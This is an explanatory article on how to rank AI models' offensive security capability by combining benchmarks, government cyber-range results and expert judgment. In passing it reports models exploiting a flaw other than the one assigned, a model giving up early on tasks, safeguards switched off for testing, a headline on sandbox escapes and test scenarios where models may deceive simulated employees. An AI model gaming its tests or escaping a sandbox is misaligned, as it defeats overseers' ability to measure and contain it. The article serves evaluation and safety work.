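# Combining expert judgment with benchmark scores to rank AI offensive security capability

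## What is being ranked, and why does no single source settle it?

Offensive security capability is how well an AI system can find, exploit and chain weaknesses in computer systems, given specified tools, budget and human help. AI developers measure it to decide who may use a model and with which safeguards. Governments and security teams follow it because it affects how fast they need to fix their own software. The evidence comes from automatically scored tests, government evaluations and people who use the models to look for flaws, and it often conflicts. Ranking the systems therefore takes judgment as well as measurement, and an older literature covers how to collect, check and combine expert judgments.

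A dispute from 2026 illustrates the problem. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said it had used the model to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, sets out both positions.

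People who considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equally capable at offensive security had good evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the same result for GPT-5.5. Both models also succeeded nearly every time on AISI's longest stand-alone tasks.

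There was also good evidence for the view that Mythos Preview was far ahead. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, an academic test built on 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The highest level on the test's scale is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model on the same set-up reached it on any. AISI also saw a gap when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

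So both camps were reading real results. They were looking at different versions of Mythos Preview and at different skills, and several of the tests in use were close to saturation, the state in which the best systems score so near the achievable maximum that a test no longer separates them. (Epoch AI later merged about fifteen tests into one index, which put the released version of Mythos Preview clearly ahead at exploiting flaws.)

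### Finding, exploiting and chaining

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working way to make a system do what it should not. An attacker needs both. Taking over a whole network also requires chaining many such steps across several machines.

A system can be good at one of these and poor at another. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that came before Mythos Preview. It was good at finding flaws in the Firefox browser, but when Anthropic's researchers asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Ranking the two models on discovery alone would have missed most of that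 difference. Mythos Preview is also uneven, though less so. It found a serious flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

Chaining steps into a full attack is another distinct skill. Many tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, but it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and could not finish Cooling Tower. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, points out that public benchmarks capture isolated skills and leave out the structure of a real intrusion, in which the attacker finds an exposed service, gets a foothold, gathers information inside and spreads from there.

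Confusing these skills leads to overstatement. Podcast host Rob Wiblin told viewers in April that the AI Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth. He took that back in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, writing that Mythos might well find major flaws in every important operating system and still be unable to string enough of them together to get in.

General ability doesn't settle the ranking either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2's cyber capability with that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

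### The conditions a ranking has to fix

Even for a single skill, the claim that model A beats model B is incomplete without the conditions of the comparison. The most basic condition is the model version, which was partly what the Mythos dispute was about. Developers save successive versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints, both named Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts on the same range.

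Benchmarks also differ in their harness (or scaffold), the software that lets a model run commands and feeds the results back to it. ExploitBench puts every model in the same harness, while ExploitGym, a larger test of 898 known flaws, runs each model in the one its developer recommends. Both choices are defensible, since a common harness isolates the model and a recommended one comes closer to what a determined user would get, but they can give different results. The only other model on the ExploitBench scoreboard to achieve arbitrary code execution did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold.

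The token budget caps how much text a model may read and write before an attempt ends. A token is a chunk of text about the size of a short word. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest stand-alone tasks on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, which turned Mythos Preview's narrow lead into a tie. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expects that scores would keep rising with a larger budget.

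The number of attempts a test allows can change how large one model's lead over another appears. Some tests report how often a single attempt succeeds, while others count a task as solved if any of 8 or 16 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Taken at face value, AISI's results on The Last Ones give a *p* of 0.3 for GPT-5.5 and 0.6 for the newer Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is then twice as likely to succeed on one attempt, but over eight attempts its lead shrinks to 99.9% against 94%. The eight-attempt figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed all week, but Cheng and colleagues note that a real exploit may get only one attempt.

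Ten attempts are also very few. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals after ten attempts each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by luck. The 6 successes against 3 on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but the completion of Cooling Tower and the ExploitBench results make the difference more believable.

Human help can be obvious, as when a specialist steers the model, or it can be a less visible part of the set-up. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview little more than a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, then let it work alone. In AISI's first two ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network. ExploitBench gives the model the patch that fixes the flaw, which reveals much about where the flaw is.

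Finally, safeguards can separate systems that are otherwise identical. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Fable has safeguards that intervene on some security tasks. The two should tie in a ranking of what the model can do, but not in a ranking of what a member of the public can get them to do. AISI switches safeguards off for some of its tests, and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not describe the models in public use.

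All of this assumes that the models were tested on the same tasks, which is not always true. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%. But according to a footnote, each lab's scores are based on different tasks. Irregular, the company that makes the test, had told Epoch AI earlier in the year that scores were comparable between labs. Both statements can be true if the task sets are equally hard, but readers can't check whether they are.

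### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is a property of the AI system under stated conditions. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that comes from using the system, so it depends on who the attacker is and what they could already do. Risk is broader still. It is the likelihood and severity of harm, which also depend on how many people want to attack, whether they can get access to the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

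A model that solves expert-level puzzles may help a beginner a lot but an expert only a little. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests large uplift for people like them, but measuring it properly requires a comparison group. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes trials in which some participants work with the AI and others with a search engine or existing tools. It also notes that developers' safety policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled ones, who may gain less from the tools at first but could do the most harm. Ranking models by uplift might give different results for low-skilled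 and highly skilled attackers.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, calls strong capture-the-flag performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. It is hard to dispute that such performance is insufficient, since the puzzles are isolated and involve no hardened real-world targets. The claim that it is necessary is more doubtful, because a model that fails to solve a puzzle alone might still help a person who gets stuck halfway.

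The distinction also answers one argument in the Mythos dispute. The absence of a catastrophe after the launch of GPT-5.5 is evidence about risk, but only weak evidence about capability. As Wiblin points out, it could mean that safeguards were working, that most breaches were still undetected, that criminals were slow to change their habits, or that Mythos really was far ahead of other models. The last explanation is the opposite of what the sceptics wanted to show. Similarly, success on a cyber range does not show that a model could attack a well-defended company. One such range, The Last Ones, has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

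### Four kinds of evidence

Public benchmarks are the easiest evidence to check, because anyone with access to a model can run the same tasks and compare the results. But the solutions may be in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

Held-out tests avoid this by keeping their tasks private, but outsiders must then take the results largely on trust. XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, published scores for six models on its own internal test of web exploits. Epoch AI used the scores but could not confirm any further details with the company.

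Official evaluations let one institute, with no model to sell, test rival companies' systems on the same range, but their coverage is uneven. AISI's December 2026 results on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, compare OpenAI models only with one another, so they cannot show which company is ahead. AISI expects to test other labs' models in the future.

Practitioners' reports concern real software, and Carlini and colleagues rightly point out that a model cannot have memorised a flaw nobody knew about. But the reports usually lack a controlled comparison. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that much extra searching would probably have turned up more flaws with any model.

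There is no agreed method for combining expert judgment with benchmark scores. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by the US National Academies, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks.

### Where expert judgment comes in

Someone has to decide how much a clear lead on ExploitBench should count against a tie on a cyber range. Some of the test scores also depend on expert judgment. AISI grades its stand-alone tasks by how long they would take a human expert, but it timed people on only a little over a third of them. It relies on experts' estimates for the rest, and says these could be too high or too low.

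Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure in which an analyst asks several experts for numerical estimates, has each say how uncertain they are, and combines the answers by a stated rule, rather than asking one specialist which model is better. This is only worth doing if the experts are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state roughly match how often the events happen.

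Suppose two sisters each tell their friends, on a hundred occasions, that they are 90% sure to arrive on time. The first is on time 91 times, so she is well calibrated even though she was late nine times. The second is on time only 55 times, so she is badly calibrated, however sincere she was, and her friends should treat her "90% sure" as little better than a coin toss. But a person can be well calibrated without knowing anything useful, for example by saying 50% before every toss of a fair coin, so scoring methods also reward answers that narrow the possibilities.

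To judge how far to trust an expert's estimates, the analyst asks seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the analyst knows, or soon will, but the expert does not. For instance, before AISI published its results for the newer Mythos Preview, someone who had seen them could have asked security specialists for a best guess and a range for how many of ten attempts on The Last Ones would succeed. The answer was six, but a careless guess could also be six, so a single question reveals little. If an expert's 90% ranges keep missing the true answers over twenty or so questions, the analyst has a reason to discount that expert's ranges on questions that nobody can check yet.

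## What do public and private test scores show?

Much of the evidence on offensive security comes from four public benchmarks. In each, a grader decides whether the model's result on a task counts, and the tester averages the results over all the tasks. The benchmarks differ in what the model must do and how it earns credit.

Cybench, the simplest test, has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions. The usual score is pass@1, the average share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. CyberGym uses 1,507 old flaws in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program but not its repaired version. Turning a crash into a working attack takes much more work, so CyberGym covers only the beginning of exploit development.

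*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can exploit 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. A model gets one two-hour attempt at each flaw. It scores 1 if it retrieves a hidden string that only unauthorised code could reach and an AI judge agrees that it used the assigned flaw. Otherwise, it scores 0. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120.

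*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit by dividing the path from a flaw to a full exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. A program checks each step. Every model gets three runs at each of the 41 flaws and keeps credit for any step it reached in any run. In the standard set-up, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got full code execution on any flaw, so all-or-nothing scoring would have shown a tie. But GPT-5.5 triggered a fault on 27 flaws and got some control inside the engine on 13, compared with 5 and 0 for Haiku.

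Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 flaws, compared with 21 in Anthropic's figure given earlier. The difference may be because the paper's headline count uses only three of the five runs collected for each Anthropic model. Partial credit can also overstate a weak model's ability. Because the models see the patch, all nine reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, which earned them points even when they got no further.

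### One set of runs, several possible scores

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% if only exploits of the assigned flaw count. But models often got in through a different flaw, and if every retrieved string counts, the lead falls to 8% (226 to 210). Wang and colleagues disabled standard defences for the main experiment. When they reran the successful tasks with those defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45, more than twice GPT-5.5's 21.

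Each of these counts is reasonable. Requiring the assigned flaw gives the cleanest comparison, but an attacker can use any flaw that works, and most real targets have their defences on. The judging also differed slightly. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview experiments with Claude as the only judge, while other companies' models had two judges. In an audit of 58 attempts, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that had used the wrong flaw. At that rate, using Claude alone would have added about five successes to Mythos Preview's 157, too few to change the ranking.

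Tests that count the best of *k* attempts report pass@k instead of pass@1. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, converts pass@1 to pass@k for a single task, but applying it to an average over many tasks can greatly overestimate pass@k. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out what 262 programs do without seeing their source code. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt. The formula predicts 96% for four attempts, but the actual figure was 68.7%. Sol could solve some programs almost every time and others almost never, so retries helped only with those in between.

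Scores also depend on how much effort a test allows. When Wang and colleagues extended the time per task to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was finished after about half an hour, with roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding more at the end. A shorter test would have made the two look closer. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because they penalise models running on slow servers, and to cost limits because prices vary widely. They allow each run 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. A turn limit is fairer in some ways, but it can also hold a model back. On a newer set of flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with the 300-turn limit and 11.5% with looser limits, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name.

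A model's working habits also affect its score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, down from 15 for its predecessor Opus 4.6, apparently because the newer model often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. When Lee and Brumley sent models reminders during a run, for example to submit what they had so far, GPT-5.5 got some control inside the engine on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 flaws to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early in technical failures.

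### Putting different tests on one scale

Averaging percentages across tests would not produce a sensible ranking. The tests differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so a model could move up just by skipping the hard ones. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and item response models, which come from educational testing, are the standard solution. They treat ability as latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the analyst has to estimate it from many results. The form that matters here is

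expected score = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose model X scores 88% on test 1 and 50% on test 2, while model Y scores 73% and 12%. Only differences in ability matter, so the analyst can choose the zero point and the unit. The easiest choice is to give test 1 a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

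The analyst converts a score back to an ability by taking the logarithm of the odds, which is the success rate divided by the failure rate. On test 1, X's ability is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, and Y's is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

X scored 50% on Test 2, so the test's difficulty equals X's ability, which is 2. Y scored 12%, which is about −2 in log odds. Y's ability is 1, one unit below the test's difficulty, so *a* × (1 − 2) = −2, and the slope *a* is 2.

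We can use the same numbers to place a model that skipped a test. If model Z took only test 2 and scored 27%, its log odds are −1. Solving 2 × (*C* − 2) = −1 gives an ability *C* of 1.5, halfway between Y and X.

This toy example has four scores and four unknowns, so the equation fits perfectly and we can't tell whether it would predict other scores well. With dozens of models and a dozen tests, there are many more scores than unknowns. The analyst picks the values that fit the real scores most closely, and large remaining errors suggest that one number per model is too simple.

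The slope explains something that otherwise looks like a contradiction. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because it leaves more of the browser's defences on. For GPT-5.5 that is true, since it fully exploited 0% of the flaws on ExploitBench and 13% on ExploitGym. For Mythos Preview it is the other way round, with 44% on ExploitBench and 17% on ExploitGym. A test with a steep slope can be harder than another for weak models and easier for strong ones. (Part of the difference has a duller cause. Many ExploitGym flaws may be impossible for anyone to exploit, and ExploitBench takes the best of three runs.)

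### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI put about fifteen security tests on one scale, using a modified version of its general capabilities index, which is built on this kind of equation. It then compared each model with the trend in the best scores since early 2025, which was roughly a straight line. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

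Being seven months ahead means that the trend would have reached that score about seven months later, not that rivals needed seven months to catch up. The two models' intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence of a tie than it looks, because both are measured against the same trend line and an error in it would shift them together.

The 7-month figure is for the version of Mythos Preview that Project Glasswing's participants received in April. Epoch AI gave the earlier checkpoint its own entry in the index, where it scored very close to GPT-5.5. Pooling the two checkpoints' results would have produced a score that described neither, which is a good reason to treat checkpoints as separate systems.

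Epoch AI also adjusted for tasks that are probably impossible. It judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treated 95% as a perfect score. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 60–70% of its flaws allow code execution, and Epoch AI set the maximum score at 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym are 17% of all the tasks but 27% of those that are probably possible.

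Epoch AI found that any ExploitGym ceiling of at least 50% gave similar results. The ceiling matters much more for high scores. If two models score 90% and 94% on a test, the gap between their log odds is 0.55 with a maximum of 100%, but 1.65, three times as large, with a maximum of 95%. Epoch AI suspects that even 95% is the wrong ceiling for CyberGym and that the test is essentially saturated. Near the top of such a test, a model's estimated lead depends mostly on a guess about how many questions are broken.

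Much of Mythos Preview's advantage came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own test of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited. Mythos Preview exploited all of them, with eight attempts allowed at each. The other three tests come from outside Anthropic, so the finding doesn't depend on the company's own test alone.

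### Saturation, contamination and the newest models

New tests are quickly becoming too easy for the best models. In May 2026, the best model in Lee and Brumley's paper fully exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI has also retired its internal capture-the-flag test and its version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because its models had saturated them.

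A perfect score can also be a sign of contamination, the leakage of test material into the training data. OpenAI reports that on one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these concerns led the company to build a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent V8 flaws, disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39% on it.

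The drop from 100% to 39% probably overstates the effect of contamination. The old score takes the best of five attempts, and some of the new flaws may not allow full code execution. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test, which it can't have memorised. With only 20 flaws, each one is worth five percentage points, so the 39% is rough. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 11.5% even with looser limits, so the new test still separates it from Astra, while the original test can no longer separate the top models.

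These are the security scores that OpenAI published in September for its own models and Anthropic's:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | – | – | 70% |
| ExploitBench, June–August flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 28.4% | 22.0% |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | – | – | 12.5% |
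| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% | – | – | – |

Many scores are missing, and ExploitGym is the only test here that includes Anthropic's strongest models. GPT-6 Astra leads Mythos 5.1 by 12 points on that test. OpenAI ran its own models without the test's six-hour limit, but says they are fast enough that this makes little difference. The order of Anthropic's models fits the company's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, which reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal security suite and did much better than Opus 5 on almost every test. GPT-6 Astra was therefore probably the best of the September models at exploit development, but the evidence comes mainly from OpenAI.

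Both companies released newer models in November, and their order is less clear. Anthropic reports improved vulnerability discovery in Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). These results come from different tests, so they don't show which model is better, and the CyScenarioBench comparison mentioned earlier doesn't help because it involves a different OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber.

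### What held-out tests add

According to *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular bases the benchmark's held-out scenarios on real incidents. The company works out the decisions the attackers faced and builds new simulated networks around them. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. The company admits that the scenarios are still artificial and its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse.

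Scores on CyScenarioBench have risen fast. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex could not complete any scenario. By June, Epoch AI had collected scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 59% for that model and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the solutions have never been public.

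The sample is only ten scenarios, though, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them. A single scenario that changes from never solved to always solved moves the average by 10 points. That is more than the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so CyScenarioBench alone can't settle their order. The gap between Astra and Sol is 32 points, which is much harder to explain by luck on one or two scenarios.

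Irregular's newer and larger test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and devices. Nobody plants a flaw for the model to find, so there is often no solution to leak. According to *FrontierCyber*, Irregular wanted a harder test because models were solving a growing share of the established ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the top "Elite" category.

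Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but its predictions were not very good, at least for AI systems, because both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. An item response model avoids this problem because it estimates difficulty from the results.

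XBOW reports the results of its private web test as odds instead of success rates. A success rate of 90% is odds of 9, and 95% is odds of 19, so an improvement of five percentage points roughly doubles the odds. Odds are a sensible unit, and the item response calculation uses their logarithm, but readers also need to know how many tasks the test had. On a test of 40 tasks, that doubling would come from two more successes. Epoch AI converted XBOW's odds back to success rates before using them.

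The owners of these tests also have commercial interests. XBOW sells security testing, and Irregular works with the laboratories whose models it grades. A high score is good publicity for an AI developer and makes a security company's services look more necessary, but outsiders can't rule out a bias in either direction.

AI developers' private suites protect against leaks from the public internet, but the developer can still see the tasks, tune its model to similar ones and choose which results to publish. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software like that in the company's internal systems, and all but one involve a previously unknown flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 comparisons. A small private test can therefore be convincing when the difference is large,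 although this one compares only OpenAI's own models.

### What an index hides

Someone ranking models on offensive skill might leave out two of the tests in Epoch AI's index, though both have some connection to security. One measures defence, by asking models to write rules that detect attacks. The other asks them to turn plain instructions into ordinary computer commands. The index also mixes tests that allow one attempt with others that count the best of 8, 12 or 16 attempts.

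Missing results can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. Epoch AI had to leave out the April Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower because AISI did not publish the model's average number of steps. That probably made the model's lead look smaller than it was. The index takes its results for OpenAI's capture-the-flag test and internal ranges from OpenAI's own reports. These results help rank OpenAI's models against one another but provide little evidence of how those models compare with Anthropic's.

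Several of the tests also overlap. Most of ExploitGym's flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, and both ExploitGym and ExploitBench use recent flaws in V8. A model that is unusually good at V8, or that had a lot of V8 material in its training data, would score higher on both. If the analyst treats such tests as independent, the interval around the model's ability will be too narrow. An index can also share tests with the official reports it is compared against. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses ExploitBench, so any agreement between it and an index that includes ExploitBench would come partly from the shared test.

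A single number also can't show that models have different strengths. The equation implies that a model with higher ability should do better on every test. But GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview 22 to 12 on ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks, which Wang and colleagues consider an especially important sign of advanced skill. Two equally good models would differ by that much about 7% of the time, so the gap might be luck, or it might be a real advantage that the overall score doesn't show. The models also differed more generally in which tasks they solved. Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 solved 26. Someone with access to both could attack more targets than with the higher-scoring model alone.

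The biggest gap in the June index was vulnerability discovery. Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so the index mostly measures exploiting them. The closest test was a private Anthropic one in which models look for flaws and then try to exploit them, with credit for causing a crash. Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Opus 4.8 61.5%. These differences are much smaller than those on ExploitBench, which suggests that Mythos Preview's lead in discovery was smaller than its lead in exploitation.

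Newer tests have begun to fill this gap. OpenAI uses SEC-bench Pro, which asks models to find 183 known flaws in two browser engines, but the public grader could not reliably tell whether a model had found the right one. OpenAI added an AI agent to check, so its scores of 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol depend partly on its own grading. With scores this high, the test may not stay useful for long. OpenAI also has a private discovery test that awards points for serious flaws, a working demonstration and a good written report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model, scored lower on it than the general-purpose Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialised model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. If so, the difference had little to do with finding flaws.

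## What do government evaluations add?

Government institutes sometimes get to run security tests on a company's model before its release, which few other outsiders can do. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment, and Constantin reports that it also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can also test models with the safeguards switched off. If a researcher with ordinary access asks a model to break into a network, the model may refuse, and a score of zero caused by a refusal doesn't show what the model can do. With the safeguards off, a failure is much more likely to reflect a lack of skill.

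AISI can also consult people who deal with real attacks. It built its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as Martin notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). But a private firm, SpecterOps, helped design and build the ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers similar ones for sale.

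### From short tasks to whole networks

AISI's older tests are a suite of short stand-alone tasks. AISI summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours, could barely measure them.

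The suite can't rank those two models either. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But AISI's April report gave Mythos Preview 73%. Its two official scores differ by 4.4 points, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed, and that is more than the 2.8 points between the two models.

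The ranges are harder. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, spread over about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI first reported 2 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and later reported 3. By July 2026, the best released models were finishing 6 or 7 attempts out of 10.

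Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It has fewer steps but went unsolved for longer, until the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it. AISI notes that the first version failed because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

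AISI planted a weak route in the earlier ranges for the attacker to find, but not in Zero Energy, whose results it published on 1 December 2026. This range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI spent five months on it and expected it to stay difficult for longer than it did.

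GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

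GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news coverage compared this with five months of human work, but Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the humans spent those months building the network, not attacking it. Nobody has reported how long a human team would need to break in.

### How much can a dozen runs show?

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 100%. If the runs are independent and the model succeeds in each with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect record is *p*^12. The lower end of a standard 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance is 2.5%, and solving *p*^12 = 0.025 gives about 0.74. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs gives a range of 72% to 100%.

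The small difference between those intervals comes entirely from the extra run, so we can't tell from the success rates which Astra model is better. A model with a success rate of only 80% would still complete 11 runs in a row about 9% of the time.

Excluding GPT-6 Astra's unfinished run is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model. But longer runs are more likely to hit a fault, so an interrupted run is more likely than most to be one in which the model was struggling. Counting it as a failure would give 11 out of 12 and reduce the interval's lower bound to 62%.

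The same method gives these intervals for the main range results:

| Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
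| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

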